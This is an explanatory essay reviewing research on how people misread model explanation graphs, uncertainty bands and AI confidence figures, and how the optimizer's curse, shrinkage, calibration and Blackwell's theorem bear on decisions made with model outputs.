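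People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had understood the graphs. In the earlier survey, people who felt they understood the graphs tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (−0.25). The two studies asked about different kinds of confidence, but a designer can't assume that users who feel sure have read a graph correctly.

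### Experts and novices

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP charts to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the two earlier studies, also worked on this one. The researchers sorted participants into experts and novices by their scores on a test of AI knowledge and checked the result in interviews. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts were still fairly early in their careers.

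On ten questions about the model and its charts, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question per person and has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are compatible with novices being anywhere from about 8 points worse to 21 points better, so they don't show which group reads graphs more accurately.

A small study like this is better suited to showing how people work. The novices spent more of their time on the tutorial, studied the charts closely, and used them to guide the whole analysis. The experts started from their own ideas about the data, skimmed the charts, and often wrote code to check things themselves. Both approaches have risks. One novice concluded from the charts that men had been more likely to survive than women, when the reverse was true, and then used this to interpret an individual prediction.

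Several of the experts instead blamed SHAP for odd patterns that came from the data or the model, and used it less as a result. Only two recognised that the charts had helped to expose the underlying problem.

A sample of 23 people is too small to show how common these habits are. But the observations suggest that if training makes people more sceptical without teaching them where a strange pattern might come from, it could reduce one kind of error and increase another.

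### The illusion of understanding

People without technical training may not notice that they have misunderstood a model. In psychology, the "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP values create this illusion.

Participants imagined that they were private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online on their own. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

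| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates alone | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate for a new borrower would fall in, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average. Online participants averaged 2.7 and supervised participants 2.9, so both groups had learned only a little.

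The difficulty arises partly because SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. In a model with interactions, the same fact can affect the estimate differently for different borrowers, so people can't reliably generalize from a few examples. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but overlooked the borrower's gender, which also affected the estimate.

Nobody took the test after seeing the estimates alone, so the study can't show whether the SHAP values improved real understanding. The final fall in the ratings may partly reflect disappointment with a hard test, since most people lowered their rating only after seeing their score. But Chromik and colleagues found that the SHAP values made online participants feel they understood more, while they could predict little of the model's behaviour.

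Supervised participants became less sure of themselves when they had to explain the model in writing, whereas online participants hardly changed their ratings at that stage. The supervised group spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with 7 for the online group. Asking users to explain a model may therefore expose gaps in their understanding only if they take the request seriously.

### How misreading can cause overtrust

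A graph can reveal a model's flaws only to someone who can read it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied this with 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw seven loan applications, each with a model's decision and a graphic explaining it. The model was biased, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in test data.

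In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of graphic. The researchers tested whether participants could tell what the model had decided and which inputs had counted toward that decision, and asked how fair they thought the model was and how much they trusted it. People who understood the graphics better tended to trust the model less, although the correlation was weak (−0.28). Their stronger impression that the model was biased statistically accounted for the whole link.

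One of the six graphics, the closest to a shape graph, used curves to show how the prediction for an applicant would change if one input changed. People who saw the curves scored 24 on average for comprehension, while those who saw a type of bar chart scored 41. Yet people who saw the curves trusted the biased model the most on average. The test favoured the bar charts because its questions were about which input mattered most, and readers of the curves had to work that out for themselves.

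Three controlled experiments then tested cause and effect. The sizes of the changes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

- Adding exact figures to the curves raised comprehension by 0.68 and lowered trust in the biased model by 0.26.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one, using an easily understood graphic, raised trust by 0.44.
- Redesigning the graphic so that the bias was less noticeable raised trust by 0.20, although the model stayed the same and comprehension hardly changed.

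In the first experiment, people with the harder-to-read graphic kept more of their trust because they were less likely to see a reason to lose it. Misreading can cause overtrust in this way. This differs from persuasion because the graph contains a warning that the reader misses. Telling such readers to be more sceptical might lower their trust in good and bad models alike, while a clearer graph would help them tell the two apart.

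The third experiment shows that comprehension scores don't always reveal when a graphic makes bias harder to notice. People answered questions about the graphic almost equally well in both versions, but the extra curves in one version made them less likely to notice the bias. Accurate but unhelpful charts had a similar effect in the experiment on the bar-exam model.

This evidence is limited because Kaufman and colleagues asked about several kinds of trust together, including whether the model was accurate and whether people would trust it to make decisions about them. The biased model was slightly more accurate than the fairer one (81.4% against 79.0%), so people who trusted it less were probably reacting to its unfairness. A graph that reveals inaccuracy, such as a spike at age 38, should also lower trust, but the experiments did not test this.

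The other limit is that they varied the graphic's clarity only for the biased model. Misreading a graph of a good model could just as easily make people trust the model too little, for example if they mistook a sensible curve for a strange one.

### Misread uncertainty bands

Many graphs show uncertainty with a shaded band or error bars, and readers often misjudge what is uncertain. A band may show how precisely researchers know an average, or how widely individual cases vary around it. More data will narrow the first kind of band towards zero but leave the second about as wide, because individual cases still differ.

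*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared the two kinds of band using an imaginary sport. Players slide boulders across ice, and whoever slides theirs farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder travels 100 metres on average, and a special one, which players can rent, averages 104 metres. Slides of both boulders have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15.3 metres.

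With a sample of $n=1{,}000$ slides, the half-widths of the two 95% bands are

$$1.96\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\approx 0.95\text{ m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96\,\sigma\approx 30\text{ m}.$$

One graph shows the uncertainty about each boulder's average slide, and the other shows the spread of individual slides. On the graph of averages, the two narrow bands are far apart, and the special boulder looks sure to win. On the graph of individual slides, the bands overlap almost completely. The special boulder beats the standard one 57% of the time.

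| | Band for the average | Band for individual slides | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price people would pay to rent it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

For someone who cares only about average winnings, the correct price is 17.5, which is 7% of 250, because the special boulder raises the chance of winning by 7 percentage points.

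Describing both kinds of uncertainty in the caption reduced the price difference but did not remove it (72 versus 54 Ice Dollars). In a second experiment, people also drew the distances they expected 100 slides to cover. Those who had seen bands for the average drew distributions that were too narrow. Stretching the axis to fit the full range of slides lowered the price they would pay, but they still greatly overestimated the chance of winning.

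Technical training may not prevent this mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three further experiments in which even experts confused the two kinds of uncertainty.

The band around a shape graph is usually of the first kind, like the error bars on the pneumonia model's curves. Suppose the car buyer sees a band of £100 either side of the age curve. This means that the model's estimate of how much age affects price on average is precise. Individual cars could still sell for £700 more or less than the model's estimate. If she takes the band as the likely error for her car, she will be too sure of the estimate and may ignore a good reason to offer less.

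Hofman and colleagues did not test shape graphs, so this is an inference from a simpler display. Misreading the band can't fully explain their results, because people who saw the spread of individual slides also overestimated the special boulder's advantage and would have paid almost three times its value.

### Comprehension, trust and actual choices

Most of these studies did not record choices of the kind a decision aid supports:

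| Study | What it measured | Choice between options in a decision task? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | Problems noticed, descriptions of axes, deployment ratings | No |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | Answers about the data and model, deployment ratings | No |
| Naqvi and colleagues | Answers about the model, observed working habits | No |
| Chromik and colleagues | Rated and tested understanding | No, nobody had to approve or refuse a loan |
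| Kaufman and colleagues | Comprehension, perceived bias, rated trust | No |
| Hofman and colleagues | Estimated chances, price people would pay | Hypothetical, with the same payment whatever they answered |

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked people to estimate effect sizes and make decisions using four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased both the estimates and the decisions. This is direct evidence that a detail of a graph can affect choices, but the graphs showed uncertain outcomes, not the workings of a model.

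Understanding a model better does not always lead to better choices. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the model's two weights guessed its estimates more accurately than people who did not, but they also stayed closer to its bad estimate for the three-bathroom flat.

A misreading may do no harm if it doesn't change which option looks best. Someone who mistakes a log-odds score for a probability will still rank patients in the right order and find the one with the highest total score. But the same mistake does matter when a doctor has to divide a scarce drug among patients.

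An experiment could test whether misreading a model's graph causes bad choices. Two groups would get the same model and the same patients, but one group would see contributions in log-odds and the other would see them as changes in each patient's risk. Participants would allocate the drug, and the researchers would count the lives saved and check what participants thought the graph meant. If the second group made better allocations, and the improvement came mainly from people who would otherwise have misread the scale, that would show that misreading causes bad choices.

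## Estimates that are too optimistic

Even a user who reads a display correctly can choose badly if the estimate it shows is too optimistic. The model may be overconfident, for example showing 80% for answers that turn out right 70% of the time. The user may also pick the best-looking of several noisy estimates, which is probably too optimistic. Checking the model's record over all cases would reveal overconfidence but not the effect of picking the best, which occurs even when the model is unbiased.

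### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. Suppose each option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimate $V_i$ whose error averages zero. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$E[V_c]\;\ge\;E[V_b]\;=\;\mu_b\;\ge\;E[\mu_c].$$

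The first step holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for $b$. The equality holds because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, and the last step holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and with noisy estimates it is usually higher.

The gap is easiest to calculate when all $n$ options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that every error is below $z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single one is. The largest error therefore averages

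$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This comes to $0.85\sigma$ for three options, $1.54\sigma$ for ten and about $2\sigma$ for thirty. If the car buyer looks at ten cars that are each worth £10,000, and the website's errors have a standard deviation of £500, the highest estimate will average £10,770.

The gap shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler's correction of 2007 gives the right figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

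| Spacing, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment, in the same units | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a spacing of 1, so the problem persists over a wider range of spacings than readers in 2006 would have thought.

### When disappointment becomes a worse choice

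A disappointed buyer may still have chosen well. If she must take one of the ten cars, they all cost the same, and she knows nothing else about them, the car with the highest estimate is still her best choice. Knowing about the curse would lower her expectations for every car without changing their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats overestimation of the winner and regret, the loss from picking the wrong option, as separate problems that can call for different corrections.

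Optimistic estimates can also lead her to choose badly if she has another option, such as keeping her money. Suppose a car costs £10,000 but is worth only £9,500 to her. She buys it only if the website's estimate is above £10,000. This takes an error of more than £500, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about £760, so on average she thinks she has gained about £260 when she has lost £500. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does the same calculation for a harmful change to an AI system that developers accept because it happened to score well when measured. Such mistakes become more likely as she compares more options. With ten cars like this one, the chance that at least one looks worth buying is 82%.

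People can also make worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be far too high. A reader's comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels add the difference between two twenty-sided dice to the true number, and the highest label is 60. Someone who picks the box labelled 60 therefore gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds.

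### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand, using the same precision rule that gives the best weight on advice. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the error in estimate $V_i$ has variance $s_i^2$, the corrected estimate under normal distributions is

$$\hat\mu_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the mean, and noisy ones furthest. It can reverse a ranking. Suppose a dealer's profits per car, in hundreds of pounds, have a prior mean of 5 and a prior variance of 4. A model predicts 12 for a rare sports car, with an error variance of 16, and 10 for a common hatchback, with an error variance of 1. Then

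$$\hat\mu_{\text{sports}}=5+\tfrac{4}{20}\times 7=6.4,\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{hatchback}}=5+\tfrac{4}{5}\times 5=9.$$

The dealer who goes by the raw figures buys the sports car for an expected profit of £640 and passes up £900.

Both raw estimates may be unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same car would average out at its true profit. But the dealer needs all the cars with a predicted profit of £1,200 to have true profits that average £1,200. Shrunken estimates have this property if the prior and the error variances are right, and the car with the highest estimate then makes its predicted profit on average.

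The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the prior. If sports cars make an average profit of 10, the same calculation gives $10+\tfrac{4}{20}\times 2=10.4$, and the sports car becomes the better buy. Another reader of the online essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. One answer is to estimate the mean and spread from the options themselves, as *SAGE* (2026) does when it corrects the measured gains of the winning prompts for a language model. This works only if the options are similar enough to share a prior. When they are, shrinkage can work well in practice. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta.

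### Picking the peak of a curve

Model graphs encourage this kind of selection. Suppose the dealer sees a curve of predicted profit against mileage and decides to buy cars at the mileage where the curve peaks. Each point on the curve is an estimate, so the dealer is choosing the highest of many estimates, perhaps without realizing it.

If the true curve is flat and the errors are equally large everywhere, the peak is an overestimate, but the dealer loses nothing by buying there. Real curves are usually noisier at the ends, where there are few past cases, so false peaks are more likely there. If the peak of £1,200 is based on a handful of cars and a lower point of £1,000 is based on hundreds, the dealer is in the same position as with the sports car and the hatchback. Error bars would show the difference in noise, but readers often misread them. A designer could draw the shrunken curve instead.

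The figure of 1.54 standard deviations doesn't apply directly to ten points on a smooth curve. Neighbouring points depend on much of the same data, so their errors are correlated and the dealer has fewer independent chances to be misled.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that selection can also exploit a model's systematic errors, which more data may not remove. For example, the apartment model adds a fixed $350,000 per bathroom, so a developer who searched for the layout with the highest predicted price would put as many bathrooms as possible into each flat. A second model of the same kind, fitted to new sales, would have much the same weight and would seem to confirm the plan. The model would look accurate in both datasets because they contain hardly any flats like the ones the developer means to build.

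Bastani and colleagues tested how large such overestimates can be by simulating the matching of refugees to cities. In their simulation, no way of assigning people could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Standard methods, which use a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove that those gains were false, and one of the teams has since produced new estimates that avoid the problem. But using a model's predictions to measure gains is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 did so.

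A safer check uses past cases in which people were given options at random. The analyst looks at the actual outcomes of those who happened to get the option the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to get it. This needs randomised data and can be very imprecise when there are many options, and a user can't do it by looking at a curve on a screen.

### Whether people allow for selection

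People do not seem to correct for selection on their own. In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if unaware that they were more likely to choose an option they had overestimated, so they were too optimistic about what they chose. This can happen without wishful thinking, because someone who estimates every option honestly will still tend to pick one they have overrated.

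Auctions provide older evidence. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

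Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, separated bidders' failure to consider what their rivals' bids reveal from a more general failure to reason about what would be true if their own bid won, and found that many participants showed only the general failure. Someone choosing from a model's list has no rிvals' bids to interpret, but could still fail in much the same way by not asking why a particular option ranked first.

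The studies above concern people's own estimates or bids, not a model's predictions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who see a model's predicted payoffs for several options and then choose among them expect too much or choose worse as a result. Mathematically, users who took these figures at face value would be disappointed, but it is unknown how often they do so or whether a graph makes it more likely than a plain list.

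### Noticing an overconfident model

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of overstated confidence more directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

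| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 |

The rate of misuse, meaning adopting wrong advice, was 28.2% with the calibrated AI and 41.3% with the overconfident one. Only 11 of the 42 people (26%) with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers (underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident). Most people with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was appropriate.

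This is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because these participants had little to go on. Li and colleagues gave right-or-wrong feedback on each answer only in a second experiment, as part of the help they offered there. Even with feedback, the difference between getting 70% and 80% of answers right is hard to see. After 20 answers, the share that are right has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the difference. Reducing that error to 5 points would take about 80 answers.

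In the second experiment, another 126 people got feedback on each practice answer and a summary of the AI's performance, and the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they adopted less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall results did not improve.

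After the warning, participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although its accuracy had not changed. Ideally, they would have adjusted only the confidence figure, reading 80% as about 70%. Showing a corrected figure might have worked better than the warning, since participants would not have had to adjust it themselves. Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately and introduced all the forms of help together, so we can't tell from their results which part caused the loss of trust.

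### Confidence that is wrong only sometimes

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be very confident about some of its mistakes. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues studied such cases in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). They asked 272 people to judge from census facts whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

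| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers meant the accuracy figure for similar people to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses. To calculate it, they trained a second model to group people by where the AI tended to fail.

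Both kinds of case-by-case information seem to have helped. People who saw confidence figures did 3.5 points better than those who saw only the AI's answer, and also better than the AI alone. But with about 50 people per group, the standard error of that 3.5-point difference is roughly 1.7 points, so the 2.5-point advantage from showing accuracy for similar people could easily be due to chance.

Behzad and colleagues picked the AI's eight mistakes so that half came with low confidence figures and half with misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the low-confidence mistakes and more likely to follow the overconfident ones. They were using the figures sensibly, but this misled them when the figures were too high. Whether such a display helps therefore depends on how many of a model's mistakes come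 with low confidence.

The experiment could not show whether disclosing weaknesses protects people from the AI's overconfident mistakes. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's confidence agreed with its accuracy for similar people, so whenever the confidence was misleadingly high, the accuracy figure was high too. A fairer test would include cases in which the AI is confident but wrong about people for whom its record is poor.

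### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerated confidence might improve their choices. Suppose someone who has no idea of the answer sees a confidence figure and moves only half as far towards it as they should, measured in log-odds. A true confidence of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. Doubling this to 1.69 gives a displayed confidence of 84%, and moving halfway towards that brings the person to the correct 70%.

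*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising cities. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their answer. In a first round, the advice was roughly calibrated and more accurate than the participants, but they changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of the confidence figures that would make people's final answers most accurate, according to that model. This distortion raised the confidence shown but never changed which answer the advice favoured.

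New participants did better with the exaggerated figures. In a replication with people in the UK, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time, and 1.7 points higher for cities, where it was right 87% of the time. The gain was statistically significant across the US and UK participants combined.

This seems to contradict the photograph experiment, in which overconfidence reduced the benefit of the AI. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. Participants in the first round had dated only 64% of the paintings correctly on their own, so almost anything that made them follow advice with 90% accuracy would have helped. Li and colleagues' AI was right only 70% of the time. Their statistical analysis suggests that even with this AI, greater adoption of its overconfident advice raised accuracy by about 3 points, while misuse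 lowered it by about 6.

Exaggerated figures have drawbacks that a short experiment won't reveal. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual answers, so nobody could discover that the figures were too high. People who use an aid for months might find out, and the photograph experiment suggests that they would then reject good advice too. Exaggeration would also harm a specialist who already gives the advice enough weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

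### Confidence aligned with the user's own judgement

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives another reason why calibrated confidence may not lead to the best choices. A reasonable person who would act on one confidence figure would also act on a higher one, other things being equal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this habit can rule out the best choices even when the figures are perfectly calibrated, because calibration averages over cases in which the user's own confidence differs.

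Suppose a dealer looks over 180 cars and feels keen or doubtful about each. A model then gives each car a 40% or a 60% chance of selling at a profit. The numbers that actually do so are:

| | Model shows 40% | Model shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer doubtful | 12 of 60 (20%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Dealer keen | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 36 of the 90 cars in the first column and 54 of the 90 in the second make a profit. Yet among the cars the dealer is keen on, those with the higher estimate are worse buys. This could happen if a fresh coat of paint that hides rust both impresses the dealer and raises the model's estimate. When the dealer is keen but the estimate is low, it may be because the engine sounds good, which isn't among the model's inputs.

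If profits and losses are the same size, the dealer should buy the keen cars at 40% and pass on the keen cars at 60%. With the right choices on the doubtful cars, this gives 132 good decisions. But any sensible-looking rule would treat a higher figure as better news, which rules this out. The best such rule is to buy everything except the doubtful cars at 40%, which gives 126.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence figures aligned if the true chance never falls when the person's confidence and the model's both rise or stay the same. They prove that with aligned figures some rule of the sensible kind is always optimal, and that a slight misalignment causes only a small loss. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. The keen dealer would then see 80% and 40% instead of 40% and 60%. The system has to ask for the user's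 judgement before showing its own, and it needs enough past cases at each level of the user's confidence.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, the same researchers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), report an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 points more likely to end with the best guess than those in the worst-aligned group.

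That comparison overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups' own evidence also differed. A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted its AI figures to improve alignment. The adjustment raised the chance of ending with the best guess by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for any improvement was weak among people who had started with the wrong guess. It removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better adjustment might achieve more.

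Alignment may also make an aid easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with perfectly aligned figures, the best rule has one cutoff for each level of the user's own confidence. If the user has four levels of confidence and the AI has twenty possible figures, the user would have to learn four cutoffs instead of what to do in each of 80 combinations. The researchers tested this with a learning algorithm on data from earlier experiments, so whether people would also learn faster is untested.

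Aligned figures can still be too optimistic. If a model adds ten percentage points to every figure, a higher figure still means a better chance, and a user who gets regular feedback can learn to set a higher cutoff. But a first-time user will read 80% as an 80% chance when the true chance is 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore recommend figures that are both aligned and calibrated where users need to interpret them directly.

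## How showing users less differs from correcting overtrust or misreading

A designer who finds that people make worse decisions with a model's graphs can correct the specific problem, such as overtrust or misreading, or remove the graphs. Removing them is easy and can improve decisions, even though someone who used information perfectly would never benefit from seeing less.

### Blackwell's result

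Suppose the car buyer sees the website's estimate, and the site then adds the car's service history. She can use the history or decide exactly as she would have without it, so her best strategy with the history is at least as good, on average, as her best strategy without it. If $V$ is what she already sees, $Z$ is the extra information and $u(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$, then

$$E\big[\max_a E[u(a)\mid V,Z]\big]\;\ge\;E\big[\max_a E[u(a)\mid V]\big].$$

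The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the other is a blurred copy of it, meaning that someone could produce the copy from the first source without knowing the truth. A score rounded to "high" or "low" is a blurred copy of the score. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to sources with finitely many possible messages.

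The result holds on average, so an accurate service history can still lead the buyer to a car that breaks down a week later. Each cause of harm violates one of the result's three premises: that she knows how the information relates to the truth, that she updates her beliefs correctly, and that she takes everything in without effort.

Information overload violates the premise that taking in information requires no effort. The buyer has to work out that a chart doesn't matter before she can ignore it, and meanwhile she may miss something that does.

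When a user misreads the graph, the premise that she knows how the information relates to the truth fails because she mistakes what the graph shows. Optimistic output harms her because the same premise fails, but in this case she doesn't know the model's record. If she did, she could adjust the figure herself and lose nothing.

The assumption that users update their beliefs correctly fails when explanations persuade them too much. Khanna and colleagues' medical students, for example, treated an explanation as extra evidence for the AI's answer. They may have been overreacting to it, or they may have believed that convincing explanations rarely accompany wrong answers. Figures on how often this happens could correct that belief, but might do little about a habit of overreacting.

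*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) considers people whose beliefs differ from the correct ones in a consistent way, such as always shifting too far in response to new information. With one narrow exception, every such bias breaks Blackwell's guarantee, because for some decision, people with that bias do better with less information. People who overreact can do worse with information than with none. People who underreact, by always stopping partway between their starting belief and the correct one, never do, but they can still do worse with more information than with less.

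### What a black-box comparison leaves open

When a model's workings are hidden, users can't be persuaded by the display, misread it or be overloaded by it, but they also lose any useful information it contains. If their decisions improve, that shows only that the display did more harm than good.

Suppose a dealer's graphs cause three bad decisions per hundred through overload and two through misreading, but also help the dealer catch four of the model's errors. Hiding the graphs would improve only one decision per hundred on balance. Hiding a second set of graphs that causes one bad decision per hundred through persuasion, and has no benefits, would produce the same result in an experiment. But keeping the first set and fixing the overload and misreading would improve five decisions per hundred.

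Both screens show the same optimistic estimate, so its optimism can't explain the difference by itself. The optimism could contribute if the graphs make people follow the estimate more closely.

### Five interventions compared

An experimenter can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the expected result if only one cause is at work. "Correct the estimate" means removing systematic optimism, for example by shrinkage, so it has no effect in rows where the estimates aren't optimistic. An asterisk marks a prediction that experiments support at least indirectly. Cells without one may still have been tested.

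| Cause | Add irrelevant charts | Flag unusual cases | Teach the graph | Correct the estimate | Hide the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | More harm* | Less harm* | Little change | No change | Harm disappears* |
| Persuasion | More harm if the charts look relevant* | Little change | Little change | No change | Harm disappears* |
| Misreading | No change | No change | Less harm* | No change | Harm disappears* |
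| Optimistic output | No change | Less harm only where the flagged estimates are the optimistic ones | No change | Less harm* | No change |

The evidence on irrelevant charts comes from Correll and colleagues' bar-exam experiment, in which extra material made people follow wrong predictions more often. Either overload or persuasion could explain this. The warning that reduced the harm in the apartment experiments might also have worked by countering either one. A flag that highlighted the three bathrooms without hinting that the estimate needs adjusting would better separate the two explanations.

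The closest evidence for teaching comes from Hofman and colleagues' boulder game, where explanatory captions reduced overpayment. Li and colleagues' photograph experiment supports correcting the estimate, since people adopted wrong advice less often when the AI was calibrated.

Several experiments have hidden the display, including the apartment experiments and Kaur and colleagues' later one, but their results don't belong to any single row.

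An intervention can affect more than one cause. Teaching people to read a graph may also make the graph less tiring to use, which would reduce overload, or make the model seem more trustworthy. An experiment that combined several interventions would therefore be more informative than five separate experiments. For instance, if teaching helps as much on a plain screen as on a crowded one, it probably isn't working by reducing overload.

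### Why two categories can beat a score

A designer can also simplify the estimate itself. Coarsening replaces a detailed score with a few broad categories, and it is already common. Some US courts see a defendant's risk on a scale from 1 to 6, and one dental program shows the risk of disease as one of three colours.

Suppose a dealer earns £200 on a good car and loses £300 on a bad one. Buying pays off only if the chance of a good car is above 60%, because $0.6\times 200=0.4\times 300$. Half of all cars are good. The model gives well-calibrated scores of 28%, 56% and 66%, each to 100 cars. The dealer overreacts by doubling each score's distance from 50%:

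| Score | What the dealer believes | Profit from buying all 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 6% | −£16,000 |
| 56% | 62% | −£2,000 |
| 66% | 82% | +£3,000 |

With the full scores, the dealer buys the cars at 56% and 66% and makes £1,000. Suppose the display instead shows only whether a score is above 60%. The cars below that cutoff have an average chance of 42%. The dealer exaggerates this to 34% and passes on all of them, but buys the cars above the cutoff and makes £3,000.

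The dealer overreacts as much as before, but the mistake no longer changes any decision. Someone who reacted correctly would make £3,000 with either display. But the dealer's result depends on the cut-off. If it is 50%, the cars above it have an average chance of 61%, so the dealer buys all 200 and makes £1,000 again.

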